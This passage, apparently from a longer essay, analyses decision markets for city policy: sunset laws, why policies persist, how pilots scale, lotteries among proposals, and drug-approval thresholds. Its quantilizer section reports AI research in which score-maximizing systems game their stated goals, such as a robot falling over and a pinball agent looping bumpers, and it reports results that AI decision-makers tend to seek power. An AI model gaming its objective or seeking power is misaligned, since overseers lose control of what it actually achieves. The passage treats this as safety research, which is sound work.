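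Even these counts depend on definitions. In 2001 the Texas commission reported 44 agencies abolished and 11 consolidated, so it must have reclassified some since. In the 2024–25 round, nine of the 12 entities under review were not subject to abolition (Texas Sunset Commission, 2025). The commission probably has most of its effect through its recommendations, 80% of which have become law since 2001. A city that copied Texas should expect to amend many more policies than it ends.

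In a 2025 study using about 60 years of state data, Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt reported a much larger association, with GDP per person rising 27%, or roughly $9,000, within ten years of a state adopting a sunset law. Abolishing a few hundred mostly small agencies could hardly have caused so large a rise. Quandt reports in the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* that the average gain is meaningfully smaller when poorly matched states are excluded, and that some groups of states show losses. The timing is more believable, because gains taper off about five years after adoption, which fits the early rush of closures. Quandt suggests that the first reviews cleared a backlog, and that agencies then learned how to survive.

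Expiry dates are also easy to weaken. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to add them to many energy rules, with new rules set to expire within five years. An agency can extend a date repeatedly, by up to five years each time, after inviting public comments (Jones Day, *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act*, 2025). The agency that wrote the rule therefore also decides whether to keep it. Manns proposes in *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (2025) that inspectors general instead compare major rules' actual costs and benefits with the original estimates, starting with a pilot.

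### Which temporary laws ended

Congress has renewed a group of temporary tax breaks so regularly since the late 1970s that people call them "extenders". It also extended President George W. Bush's temporary tax cuts. In March 2006, it renewed most of the expiring parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law it had passed after the September 11 attacks in 2001.

Other laws did end, including the 1994 ban on certain assault weapons, which lapsed after ten years despite proposals to make it permanent. Congress renewed the law on independent counsels, who investigated senior officials, several times before letting it expire. Neither lapse proves that the law had failed. To renew the weapons ban, both houses of Congress and the president had to agree, whereas its opponents only had to block a vote. When a tax break lapses, by contrast, the people who benefited from it owe more tax and know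 whom to blame.

### Why policies persist

Even rational voters can keep a policy that most of them would be glad to have replaced. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, show this with an example that needs no psychological bias toward the status quo. Put in terms of 100 workers, 40 work in an export industry and 60 in a protected one. Opening the country to trade would make 60 workers better off by 0.2 each and 40 worse off by 0.2 each, for a total gain of 4. The winners are the 40 export workers and 20 protected workers who will move into exporting, but nobody knows which 20. Each protected worker therefore expects

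(20 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.2) ÷ 60 = −0.067,

and the reform loses by 60 votes to 40. If a government imposed it anyway, 60 workers would vote to keep it. Fernandez and Rodrik think this helps explain why businesses in South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed trade reforms and later became their firmest defenders.

Voters can also make the opposite mistake and pass a reform that leaves most of them worse off. They can reverse that decision once they see the results, but if they reject a reform, they don't learn whether it would have helped them.

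A decision market whose index measured average income would approve the trade reform, because traders wouldn't need to know who the winners were. A temporary reform is harder to judge. Suppose a worker can spend $6,000 on retraining to earn $2,000 a year more under the reform. Retraining is worthwhile if the reform is permanent, but not if it will end in two years. If nobody retrains, the trial shows little gain. Fernandez and Rodrik find that voters will reject some temporary reforms that they would accept if they were permanent.

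If people do invest, they have a reason to defend the policy. *Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1995) models a company that can move to a subsidised industry at a cost. Suppose it earns $10 million where it is, would earn $14 million in the subsidised industry, and pays $3 million each time it moves. Before moving, it would pay up to 14 − 3 − 10 = $1 million to have the subsidy. After moving, it would pay up to 14 − (10 − 3) = $7 million to keep it, because losing the subsidy would mean paying to move back. The difference is always twice the moving cost. If lobbying costs $4 million, the company would not have lobbied for the subsidy but will lobby to renew it.

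Politicians who foresee that a subsidy will stay in place may refuse it, even if it would do good for a few years. The model assumes that only the company lobbies. If taxpayers organised as well, they could outbid the company.

The political scientist Paul Pierson gave a different explanation in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), which examines why Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut social programmes less than they had hoped. Large programmes had produced organised groups of beneficiaries who would notice any cut, while the savings to each taxpayer were small. Coate and Morris object to simple versions of this argument because a group strong enough to defend a farm subsidy could presumably have won it in the first place. Their objection is fair if the group already existed, but weaker if the policy created it, for example by bringing 2,000 households to a flood plain.

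### How far pilots predict results at scale

The best evidence on small trials comes from nudges, which are minor changes such as rewording a letter to get more people to claim a benefit. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares trials published in academic journals with 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest government nudge units in the United States. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points (33.4%) in the published trials and by 1.4 points (8.0%) in the government units' trials. A city writing to 100,000 households would therefore expect 8,700 extra responses if it relied on the journal average, but only 1,400 if it used the government average.

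DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of that gap, so most of it doesn't come from nudges getting weaker as they spread. Journals tend to print striking results, which makes this another case of the optimizer's curse. Differences between the nudges explain most of the rest. For example, government units often send letters, while academics can more easily talk to people face to face. The study compares different nudges in different places, so it doesn't measure what happens when a government expands a particular pilot.

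In a 2020 version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the government units' results. Most forecasters guessed too high, but people who worked professionally on nudges were almost exactly right. This is encouraging for decision markets if such people trade and have enough money to correct everyone else's errors.

Expanding a pilot can change its effects. A job-training course may help 100 people by giving them an advantage over others seeking the same vacancies, which cannot work for everyone. Larger programmes may also run short of good staff. When California cut class sizes across the state in 1996, partly because a trial in Tennessee had gone well, schools had to hire many teachers who lacked full credentials. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) looks at two other influences: how motivated people already are and whether a nudge merely replaces something else they would have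 done.

Places that volunteer for pilots may also be unusual. In 2015 the economist Hunt Allcott published a study of 111 trials of a programme that sent households reports on their energy use. Predictions from the first ten sites substantially overstated the savings at the other 101.

People may also behave differently because a trial will decide the policy. A bus company that wants a permanent contract will send its best drivers to the pilot route. Landlords who dislike a trial rent cap might leave flats empty for a year to make the cap look bad, even if they wouldn't do so under a permanent one. Random assignment doesn't remove these effects, because everyone in the trial can have the same incentive.

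### Do governments act on the results?

The value of waiting to learn, or quasi-option value, depends on someone using what the pilot shows. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) followed up 73 nudge trials run in 30 US cities between 2015 and 2019. They asked the 67 city departments involved whether they had adopted the tested version.

Cities had adopted the nudges they tested in 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which ones. *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* (Collins, 2024) reports that cities adopted 25% of the nudges even where the estimated effect was negative. The best predictor was whether the trial had changed a letter or message the city already sent or had introduced a new one. Changes to an existing letter tended to survive because the city would send that letter again the next year.

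DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, so inertia explains the pattern better than the cost of new letters does. Experts and practitioners had expected the evidence to matter more than it did.

A city might pay more attention to the results of a large reform than to those of a reworded parking reminder, but a pilot still needs a decision date and a rule for using its results. The city could set both by opening a decision market on renewal as soon as the results come out and ending the pilot unless the forecast meets the margin.

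### Pricing the chance that a temporary policy stays

Interest groups have good reason to estimate how long a policy will last because, as Gersen points out, a temporary benefit should be worth less to them than a permanent one unless they expect an extension. Suppose a subsidy pays a company $1 million a year, and the company values each year's payment at 0.9 times the previous year's. A permanent subsidy is then worth $10 million and a five-year one $4.1 million, but the five-year subsidy is worth $8.7 million if it has a 90% chance of renewal every five years. *The pivotal politics of temporary legislation* (2015) also treats the expectation of renewal as at least as important as renewal itself.

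A decision market should make the same calculation for the public. Suppose a subsidy raises the index by 1 point in each of its first five years, while a new industry gets started, and lowers it by 1 point in every year after that. Contracts that cover only the first five years show a gain of 1 point a year however long the subsidy really lasts. Over 20 years, the total is a gain of 5 points if the subsidy ends on time. If it has a 90% chance of renewal each time it expires, the expected total is

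5 − 5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³) = −7.2 points.

The subsidy does more harm than good once the chance of renewal exceeds about 54%. The contracts therefore need to run well past the expiry date, so that traders must consider whether the policy will really end.

If the same market also decides on renewals, it should let this subsidy lapse in year five, and traders can take that into account from the start. But legislators might renew it, or the market might if people have built their businesses around it. Suppose ending the subsidy would close factories and lower the index by a total of 8 points, while keeping it loses 1 point a year. On a five-year contract, renewal loses 5 points and looks better than ending the subsidy, and the same comparison will favour renewal again five years later. On a 20-year contract, keeping the subsidy loses 20 points, so ending it now is better.

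The city could also ask traders how likely a policy is to stay. A contract could pay a dollar if the policy is still in force in year six, with a refund if the city never adopts it. Supporters might sell these contracts cheaply to make the policy look temporary and so get it adopted. But if the city adopts it, their trades are not refunded, and someone who sold at $0.40 a contract really worth $0.90 expects to lose $0.50 on each.

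That price would also help the city protect values the index omits. If the subsidy damages a river by 0.2 points a year, a five-year term uses 1 point of the river's cumulative damage budget. With a 90% chance of each renewal, the expected damage over 20 years is 3.4 points. The city could deduct all 3.4 points from the budget at the start and restore the unused part if the subsidy ends. Otherwise, proposers could fit more harmful policies into the budget by adding expiry dates that nobody expects to take effect.

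## Choosing by lottery among acceptable proposals

Margins, caps and expiry dates can still leave a city with more acceptable proposals than it can adopt. Suppose 1,000 proposals compete for one riverside site. If the city takes the one with the highest forecast, it also selects as strongly as possible for errors in the index. It could instead keep the 50 with the highest forecasts and choose one at random, so that a single flawed proposal rarely wins. Decision markets can also use chance to stop traders from profiting from false forecasts, but that requires a different kind of lottery.

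### Quantilizers

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to systems that maximize a score. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, describes an AI system that has to reduce cancer rates. It could do so by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. A maximizer would choose this if it scored highest, but a quantilizer rarely would, because hardly anyone would try it.

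A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D over the options, which represents what a trusted decision-maker might choose. It ranks the options by score, keeps the top ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability in D, and picks one of them at random in proportion to D. If q is 100%, it imitates the trusted decision-maker.

Let Q(a) be the chance that the quantilizer picks option a. Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution can make an option at most 1/q times as likely as before, so

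Q(a) ≤ D(a) ÷ q.

Now let c(a) be the option's hidden cost, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the options gives

expected cost of the draw ≤ expected cost under D ÷ q.

A lottery limits the risk from harmful proposals even if nobody knows which ones they are. Suppose a trusted source supplies the 1,000 proposals, and one of them would ruin the city in a way the index doesn't measure. If the city draws from the top-scoring 5%, with each of those 50 proposals equally likely, the risk of ruin is at most 1 in 50, or 2%. If it always takes the highest scorer, the risk could be 100%, because the ruinous proposal might score highest.

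A 2% risk is still high for a decision that the city makes repeatedly. If the city makes 30 such draws, each from a new list with one ruinous proposal, the chance of ruin is up to 45%, compared with 3% if it ignores the scores and draws from all 1,000. To keep the risk over 30 draws below 5%, it would have to draw from the best 59%. If forecast gains follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average forecast gain would then be only 0.66 points, compared with 2.06 for the best 5%.

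Drawing separately for each step can also make a disaster more likely than drawing once for a whole plan. Suppose a disaster requires three particular steps, and a trusted decision-maker would choose each one independently 5% of the time. The decision-maker would then take all three 0.0125% of the time. If each step scores highest among its alternatives, three separate draws from the best 5% of choices would take all three every time. A single draw from the best 5% of complete three-step plans would do so at most 0.25% of the time. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions and finds that the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

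A city could get nearly the same protection with far fewer markets by drawing 20 trusted proposals at random, opening markets on those alone, and adopting the one with the highest forecast. The ruinous proposal has a 2% chance of being among the 20, so the risk is no higher than before, and the average forecast gain falls only from 2.06 points to 1.87. Trading would also be more active than in a draw from 50 finalists, where each has a 2% chance of adoption and a trader who forgoes two weeks' interest would need to find a pricing error of about 8% to break even.

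### How much selection is worthwhile

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) uses the bound to guarantee a minimum expected total effect. If the effects left out of the score are never positive, and their average harm across trusted options is k, a quantilizer's expected total effect is at least its average score minus k ÷ q. Suppose k is 0.05 points, and index gains follow the same bell curve as before, with a mean of zero and no forecast error.

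| Share kept (q) | Average index gain | Largest expected harm | Guaranteed average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 5.00 | −2.33 |

Drawing from the top 10% gives about the best guarantee here. The city would need to know k to calculate this, but it could roughly estimate k by studying the side effects of past policies.

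The guarantee weakens quickly if policies can also do unmeasured good. An average harm of 0.05 points could then include much larger harms offset by unmeasured benefits, and the selection might keep the harmful policies and drop the beneficial ones. If a policy's unmeasured benefit can be as high as 1 point, Carey's formula subtracts another 19 points from the guarantee at q = 5%, which makes it worthless. If unmeasured harm has a known limit but unmeasured benefit does not, the best guarantee comes either from taking the top scorer or from imitating the trusted decision-maker. If neither has a limit, only imitation offers any guarantee.

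Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, using recordings of people doing them. In one, the stated goal was for a hopping robot to lean forward, and the true goal was for it to travel. A system that maximized the stated goal leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, another maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely. The quantilizers beat the maximizers on the true goal in all three tasks. They did clearly better than plain imitation only in the hopping task, and somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, and learning from a limited set of recordings adds errors that the theorem does not account for.

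*When to use quantilization* lists conditions for a suitable task. Doing modestly better than a person must be enough, and everything important must be in either the stated goal or the human demonstrations. The system must not make huge unseen benefits less frequent, and the scores must vary enough to make selection worthwhile. Choosing among road-repair plans might qualify. Responding to a new epidemic probably would not, because ordinary responses may all be inadequate.

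### When proposers supply the entries

The guarantee also depends on where the proposals come from. Suppose a developer submits 40 versions of one harmful scheme, and all of them score high enough among the 1,000 entries to take 40 of the 50 places in the draw. The risk of adopting the scheme is then 80%. The theorem still holds, since the harmful share of the entries (4%) divided by the share that reaches the draw (5%) is 80%. But the entries no longer represent what a trusted decision-maker would do.

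In the discussion of *When to use quantilization*, a reader brings up teachers paid according to their students' test scores. Someone replies that picking a teacher at random from those above some threshold doesn't guarantee that their scores are mostly honest, because every teacher may be exploiting the test as far as possible. A city choosing among proposals by lottery faces the same problem, even if nobody submits duplicates.

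Entry fees discourage people from flooding the lottery with proposals. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) argues that adding a question should not be free in a different kind of market, where traders can add new ones. Under Hanson's illustrative rules, each entry costs $100,000, so 40 entries would cost $4 million for an 80% chance at the $1 million reward. That would be a bad investment for someone who wants only the reward, but a developer who would make $10 million from the scheme would still find it worthwhile. The same fee would deter honest proposers, who would have only a 2% chance of winning even if they reached the final 50. The reward would have to rise to $5 million for those finalists to break even.

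The city could give each group of similar proposals a single ticket, but proposers would disguise their duplicates, and somebody would have to judge which proposals are similar. A more trustworthy base distribution might consist of policies that other cities have kept for at least ten years, weighted by how many cities have them. Their long use gives some evidence about harms nobody thought to measure, but this distribution excludes anything new. A citizens' panel could write new proposals without seeing any market prices, but the quality of the draw would then depend on the panel's imagination.

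A trusted base distribution also affects whether a quantilizer seeks power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove that many ways of choosing, not just maximization, tend to keep options open under most goals. In their Pac-Man example, going left leads to a deadly ghost, and going right leads to either a cherry or an apple. A maximizer goes left only if it ranks the ghost first, which happens in a third of the possible rankings. A quantilizer that treats the three outcomes as equally likely and keeps the top third does the same. But if the base distribution puts 90% of its probability on the ghost, a quantilizer that keeps the best half meets the ghost at least 80% of the time, whatever its goal.

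A law that lets a city seize any property would help it pursue almost any index. If 1% of ordinary proposals expand the city's power in this way, they could make up 20% of the best 5%, from which the lottery draws.

### Randomness that keeps forecasts honest

The other reason to choose by lottery is that always choosing the option with the best forecast can reward false forecasts, as the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, illustrates the problem with a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert who knows that A's true chance is 70% earns nothing by raising A's forecast to 70%, because the manager will still hire B and cancel all bets on A. If the expert also pushes B's forecast below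 70%, the manager hires A and the expert is paid for improving A's forecast. Another expert could profit by correcting B's forecast, but only if there is still time to trade.

Chen and colleagues' solution is to give every option some chance of selection and divide each payoff by that chance. If the manager hires A with probability d, a correct forecast about A earns

d × (1 ÷ d) × ordinary payoff = ordinary payoff

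on average, so the expert gains nothing by changing who gets the job. They prove that a rule cannot make honesty the best policy for every forecast unless every option has some chance. They also admit that the promise is not credible, since managers prefer to hire the faster developer. A city could make it more credible with a public draw that the law made binding.

Their proof does not cover traders with an outside stake in the decision, but dividing payoffs by the chance of selection makes manipulation more expensive for them too. The haulage company that sold adoption contracts 1 point too cheaply would have received a refund if it blocked the congestion charge. If the city kept a 1% chance of adopting the charge and multiplied losses by 100, the company would expect to lose 1 point per contract.

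The drawback is that scaling the payoffs also scales the collateral, the money traders must deposit to cover possible losses. Suppose Ana buys 100 contracts at $101, expects the index to average 103 if the charge is adopted, and could lose at most $20 on each contract. In an ordinary market she needs $2,000 of collateral. If the charge has a 1% chance of adoption and payoffs are multiplied by 100, she needs $200,000. She expects to gain $200, but two weeks' interest on the collateral at 4% a year is about $307, so she doesn't trade. Without the multiplication, her expected gain is $2 and the interest is about $3. Scaling the payoffs makes the options equally rewarding to forecast, but it doesn't raise the return on money deposited to trade on an unlikely one.

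In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) move this risk from traders to the organiser. For example, a contract that costs $0.60 could pay $100 if the city picks an option that had a 1% chance of being picked and the option succeeds. Buyers can lose only what they paid, but they lose it whenever the city picks something else. An organiser who sells 1,000 of these contracts collects $600 and might owe $100,000. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on part of this risk, since insuring it requires no knowledge of the policy.

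The organiser's budget limits how small each option's chance of being chosen can be. If the largest unscaled payment on an option is $10,000 and the budget is $1 million, Chen and colleagues' formula gives that option a minimum chance of 1%. With 60 such options, the best one gets at most a 41% chance, so the city would usually adopt something worse.

A quantilizer breaks the rule that every proposal must have some chance of being chosen, because it gives none to proposals outside the top group. A city could fix that by drawing from all 1,000 proposals in 5% of its decisions. A proposal outside the best 50 would then have a 0.005% chance of being chosen. Payoffs on it would be multiplied by 20,000, so Ana would need $400,000 of collateral for a single contract.

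Choosing at random is much less of a drawback when a wrong choice does little harm. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA to forecast which social science findings would hold up if other researchers repeated the work. Only about 250 of 3,000 publications would be tested this way, so the project planned a decision market in which every study had some chance of being tested. In the simplest example, each study has a 5% chance and payoffs are multiplied by 20.

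Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues put the idea into practice in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2025). They had 162 social scientists trade on 41 experiments, knowing that the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two drawn at random would be repeated. Of the high-priced experiments, 83% replicated, against 33% of the low-priced ones. The traders clearly had some ability to predict which findings would replicate, but this was an easier problem than forecasting what a policy will cause, because choosing to repeat an experiment doesn't affect whether its finding is true.

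### Does randomness make futarchy unworkable?

Some critics argue that a government can't both randomize decisions to find out what its policies cause and let the market decide. Randomizing a small share of decisions does little to reduce decision selection bias. In the earlier example, the wasteful bronze bull passed with a price gap of 3.5 points because approval was a sign of a strong economy. If the city decides 5% of cases by coin flip, the gap falls only to 3.3 points. The city would have to decide 87.5% of cases that way to bring the gap to zero.

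The alternative is to count bets only when a coin flip decides, and to use the prices as advice the rest of the time. Prices should then reflect what the policy causes, but manipulation becomes cheap. Suppose a coin flip decides 1% of cases, and officials follow the higher price in 80% of the others. A company that bids up the price of giving it a contract wins the contract through that advice 79.2% of the time and pays for its bets 0.5% of the time. For a $1 million contract, it could lose up to $158 million when its bets count and still come out ahead on average. An honest opponent would have to tie up money in bets that count only 0.5% of the time, and find an error of about 31% to beat bank interest.

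This is a serious objection to using a small amount of randomness alone, but combining randomness with a margin can work better. Hanson has raised the possibility of using randomness only to reject policies, so that a government never has to adopt one the market dislikes. Suppose traders can see that the economy is strong but expect the bull to pass, so they don't bother to correct a rejection price of $101. If the city rejects 5% of approved policies at random, a contract bought at $101 has a 5% chance of counting and paying $105. The expected profit of $0.20 is more than two weeks' interest of about $0.15, so traders buy until the price reaches about $101.90. The adoption price is $104.50, so the bull still passes a simple comparison but fails a margin of 3. Without a margin, the city would have to reject about a third of approved policies to stop the bull from passing.

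The collateral problem may also have a financial solution. Suppose a public draw picks one of 200 markets, and only that market's bets count. A company sells a claim on each market that pays $20,000 if the draw picks that market. At the fair price of $100, the 200 claims bring in exactly the $20,000 the company will have to pay out. A trader can then use a $100 claim as collateral for a $20,000 bet. The trader would lose the $100 in 199 cases out of 200 and would have to spread bets over many markets. Manipulators could buy the same claims, but they would no longer be the only ones willing to tie up so much money.

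*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) describes a method that avoids random decisions. The decision-maker keeps some evidence about the options private, and experts earn money by predicting that evidence instead of the final outcome. Their pay doesn't depend on the decision, so the decision-maker can always choose the option that looks best. For example, a city might commission a study of two bus routes, keep the results sealed, and let traders bet on them. In simulations where each piece of evidence was right two-thirds of the time, learning agents did about as well as a statistical model that had all the evidence. The method requires the city's evidence to be independent of the traders' and to stay secret. If the study left out the same harm as the index, the traders would have no reason to reveal it.

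### Lotteries for research grants

Several research funders already choose by lottery among acceptable proposals. Since 2013 the Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer Grants, worth NZ$150,000 each, by lottery among applications that a panel considers viable and potentially transformative. Mengyao Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants and reported in 2020 that 63% of the 126 who replied found a lottery acceptable for these grants and 25% did not. Only 40% supported one for other types of grant.

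The Swiss National Science Foundation uses chance more sparingly. Since 2021 it has allowed panels to draw lots among applications near the funding line that they cannot separate on quality. Rachel Heyard and colleagues proposed a statistical way to identify these applications. A model estimates each application's rank and the uncertainty around it, and the draw includes those whose likely range crosses the funding line. A city could similarly draw lots among proposals whose forecasts differ by less than the noise in market prices.

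In 2022 the British Academy began a trial that awarded its small research grants by lottery among the applications that met its quality standard. The Academy reported more applications, and winners from a wider range of ethnic backgrounds and institutions. The trial had no comparison group, so publicity about the change may explain some of this. The reported results also don't show whether the research improved. Funders have an advantage over a decision market because they can limit each researcher to one application, which makes it difficult to flood the draw.

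The political theorist Peter Stone gives a general argument for such draws in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011). A lottery keeps all reasons out of a decision, good and bad. It is therefore most useful when good reasons no longer separate the options and bad ones, such as favouritism, might otherwise influence the choice. On this view, a panel should first apply every good reason, and draw lots only among the applications that remain tied.

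In a decision market, there is nearly always some reason to prefer one proposal, because forecasts rarely tie exactly. If two proposals have corrected forecast gains of 1.3 and 1.2 points, drawing lots between them loses 0.05 index points on average. That loss is small if the index omits much of what people care about, or if a supporter could easily have pushed one price up by a tenth of a point. If the forecast gains are 3 and 1 points, a draw loses a full point on average, and Stone's argument no longer applies. The case for a lottery then depends on Taylor's bound, and therefore on whether the city has a base distribution it can trust.

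## What cautious approval rules cost

A rule that blocks bad policies also blocks some good ones. A false approval means adopting a policy that does more harm than good, and a false rejection means turning down one that would have done more good than harm. Statisticians call similar mistakes Type I and Type II errors. A higher adoption margin reduces false approvals but increases false rejections.

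If each policy adopted in the earlier numerical model also does 0.3 points of harm to values the index omits, a proposal is worth adopting only if it would raise the index by more than 0.3 points. About 38 of 100 proposals would do so.

| Margin | Adopted | False approvals | False rejections | Index gain | Gain after omitted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 19 | 7 | 28.2 | 13.2 |
| 0.6 | 34 | 9 | 14 | 25.8 | 15.7 |
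| 1 | 24 | 5 | 19 | 22.0 | 14.8 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 31 | 10.4 | 8.0 |

If policies did no omitted harm, any margin would only reduce gains. With 0.3 points of omitted harm, the margin formula gives a best margin of 0.6, which gains 2.5 points more than having no margin. (If traders already correct their forecasts for noise, the equivalent margin is 0.3.) A margin above about 1.3 is worse than none. High margins probably lose more than the table shows, because they also discourage trading.

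With a margin of 2, the government makes one false approval but misses 31 of the 38 worthwhile policies. This rule would look excellent if we counted only the harm done by adopted policies and ignored the lost benefits of the missed ones.

### The drug lag

Drug approval is the best-studied case of this trade-off. From 1938, American companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but they could sell it if the agency did not object within 60 days. As Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas explain in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 also required companies to show that a drug worked. The amendments gave the FDA power over human trials and effectively ended automatic approval, so companies now had to wait for the agency to approve a drug before selling it. The average review took seven months in 1962 and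 27 months after 1967.

Congress passed the amendments after thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. The FDA had never approved thalidomide. Wardell and Lasagna argue in *Regulation and Drug Development* that the new requirements would not have prevented such a disaster.

The number of new drugs reaching the American market fell afterwards, from 233 between 1957 and 1961 to 76 between 1967 and 1971. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compared the two countries to see what American patients were missing. From 1963, Britain reviewed drugs for safety before sale, but it did not require formal proof that they worked until 1971.

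By the end of 1971, 77 of the 180 new drugs in the comparison were available only in Britain and 21 only in the United States. Of the 82 available in both, 43 had reached Britain first, by an average of 2.8 years, and 25 had reached the United States first, by an average of 2.4 years. People called the American delay the drug lag. *The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, still found an average lag of 1.9 years in both halves of the last ten years it studied.

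Wardell (1974), in *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag*, found that Britain's earlier access to new drugs led to more poisonings from them, but that these were a very small part of all harm from drugs. Wardell concluded that Britain had gained on balance, partly because it monitored drugs more closely after approval.

Delay can easily outweigh the gain from a good margin. If the government in the numerical model uses the best margin but takes two years longer to adopt each policy, and counts a point next year as 0.9 of a point today, its total gain falls from 15.7 points to 12.7. That is less than the 13.2 points it would get by immediately adopting every proposal with a positive forecast.

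### Peltzman's estimate and its critics

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the cost of the 1962 amendments. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, he found that they halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one. He put the net cost, in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented, at $300 million to $400 million a year. He also found that the amendments did little to screen out useless drugs. In three sets of expert judgments he examined, fewer than 10% of new drugs were rated ineffective both before and after 1962.

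Peltzman used the relationship between new drugs and demand from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how many drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments. He then attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments. Grabowski and colleagues object that other things changed too. Researchers may have used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s, thalidomide had made companies and doctors more careful, and safety tests were becoming more elaborate and expensive.

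Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate these causes, since most of them should have affected both countries. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell to about a sixth of its former level in the United States and to about a third in Britain. The amendments roughly doubled the cost of a new American drug if the British decline shows what would have happened without them. More detailed estimates gave an increase by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which explains over a third of the total rise in cost. Grabowski and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that would understate the effect of regulation.

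Peltzman therefore probably overstated the amendments' effect, but it was still large. The FDA at first replied that the missing drugs were mostly unimportant. That is hard to check because experts disagree about which drugs were important, though most academic lists of important drugs also showed a decline.

### Deaths that nobody traces to a delay

If an approved drug damages people's hearts, doctors can identify the patients who took it and compare them with others. But when the FDA delays a drug that would have prevented heart attacks, the people who die without it look like any other heart patients. In FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), the economist Alex Tabarrok writes that these people lie in an "invisible graveyard". Newspapers report the victims of a bad approval and blame the FDA, so its officials have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than rejecting a good one.

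Wardell and Lasagna tried to estimate how many people died because a safer drug was approved late. Britain approved a benzodiazepine sleeping pill about five years before the United States did. Benzodiazepines were much less dangerous in an overdose than the older barbiturates. During those years, sedatives and sleeping pills accidentally killed at least 3,700 Americans. Wardell and Lasagna estimate that about a third of these deaths, or roughly 1,200, could have been prevented if American doctors had switched to the new pills as readily as doctors in New Zealand did. Hardly anyone noticed these deaths, although a new drug that killed as many people would have caused a scandal. The estimate is rough because it assumes that deaths would have fallen in line with prescriptions.

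A decision market makes the loss from rejecting a proposal easier to see. If a proposal is rejected because its forecast gain is 0.8 points and the margin is 1, anyone can look up what traders thought society gave up. Traders also have no reputation to protect from a bad approval, but the officials who set the margin do, and they may set it too high for the same reasons that the FDA delays drugs.

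### A different threshold for each disease

The FDA's usual statistical standard gives a drug that does nothing a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculate the threshold that would minimize the combined harm to patients from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. It is between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few useful treatments, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer.

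The calculation compares the harm of approving a useless drug with side effects to the harm of rejecting one that works. An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) measures the second harm by the severity of the disease:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people with the disease).

The paper weights each year lived with disability by the severity of the condition, and all the figures are for the United States in 2010. The same formula gives 0.07 for the side effects of medical treatment, and the paper uses that value for every drug. The calculation also determines the size of the trial. A larger trial leads to fewer errors, but it exposes more patients to a drug that may not work and delays access for everyone else if it does.

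| Disease | Severity | Best threshold | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Leukemia | 0.21 | 6.4% | 1,724 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

To see why the threshold for pancreatic cancer is so high, suppose companies test 200 pancreatic cancer drugs in trials of this size, and half of them work. With a threshold of 2.5%, about 81 working drugs and two or three useless ones pass. With a threshold of 27.9%, about 99 working drugs and 28 useless ones pass. The looser threshold is better for patients even though it adds about 25 useless drugs and only 18 working ones, because missing a working drug does about ten times as much harm as approving a useless one.

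The results depend heavily on what share of drugs work. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that half do. If 60% of pancreatic cancer drugs worked, the best threshold would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%, and it would fall if fewer than half worked.

A lower standard may itself reduce the share of drugs that work, because companies choose which drugs to test. A company that knows its drug is useless can still profit from a trial if

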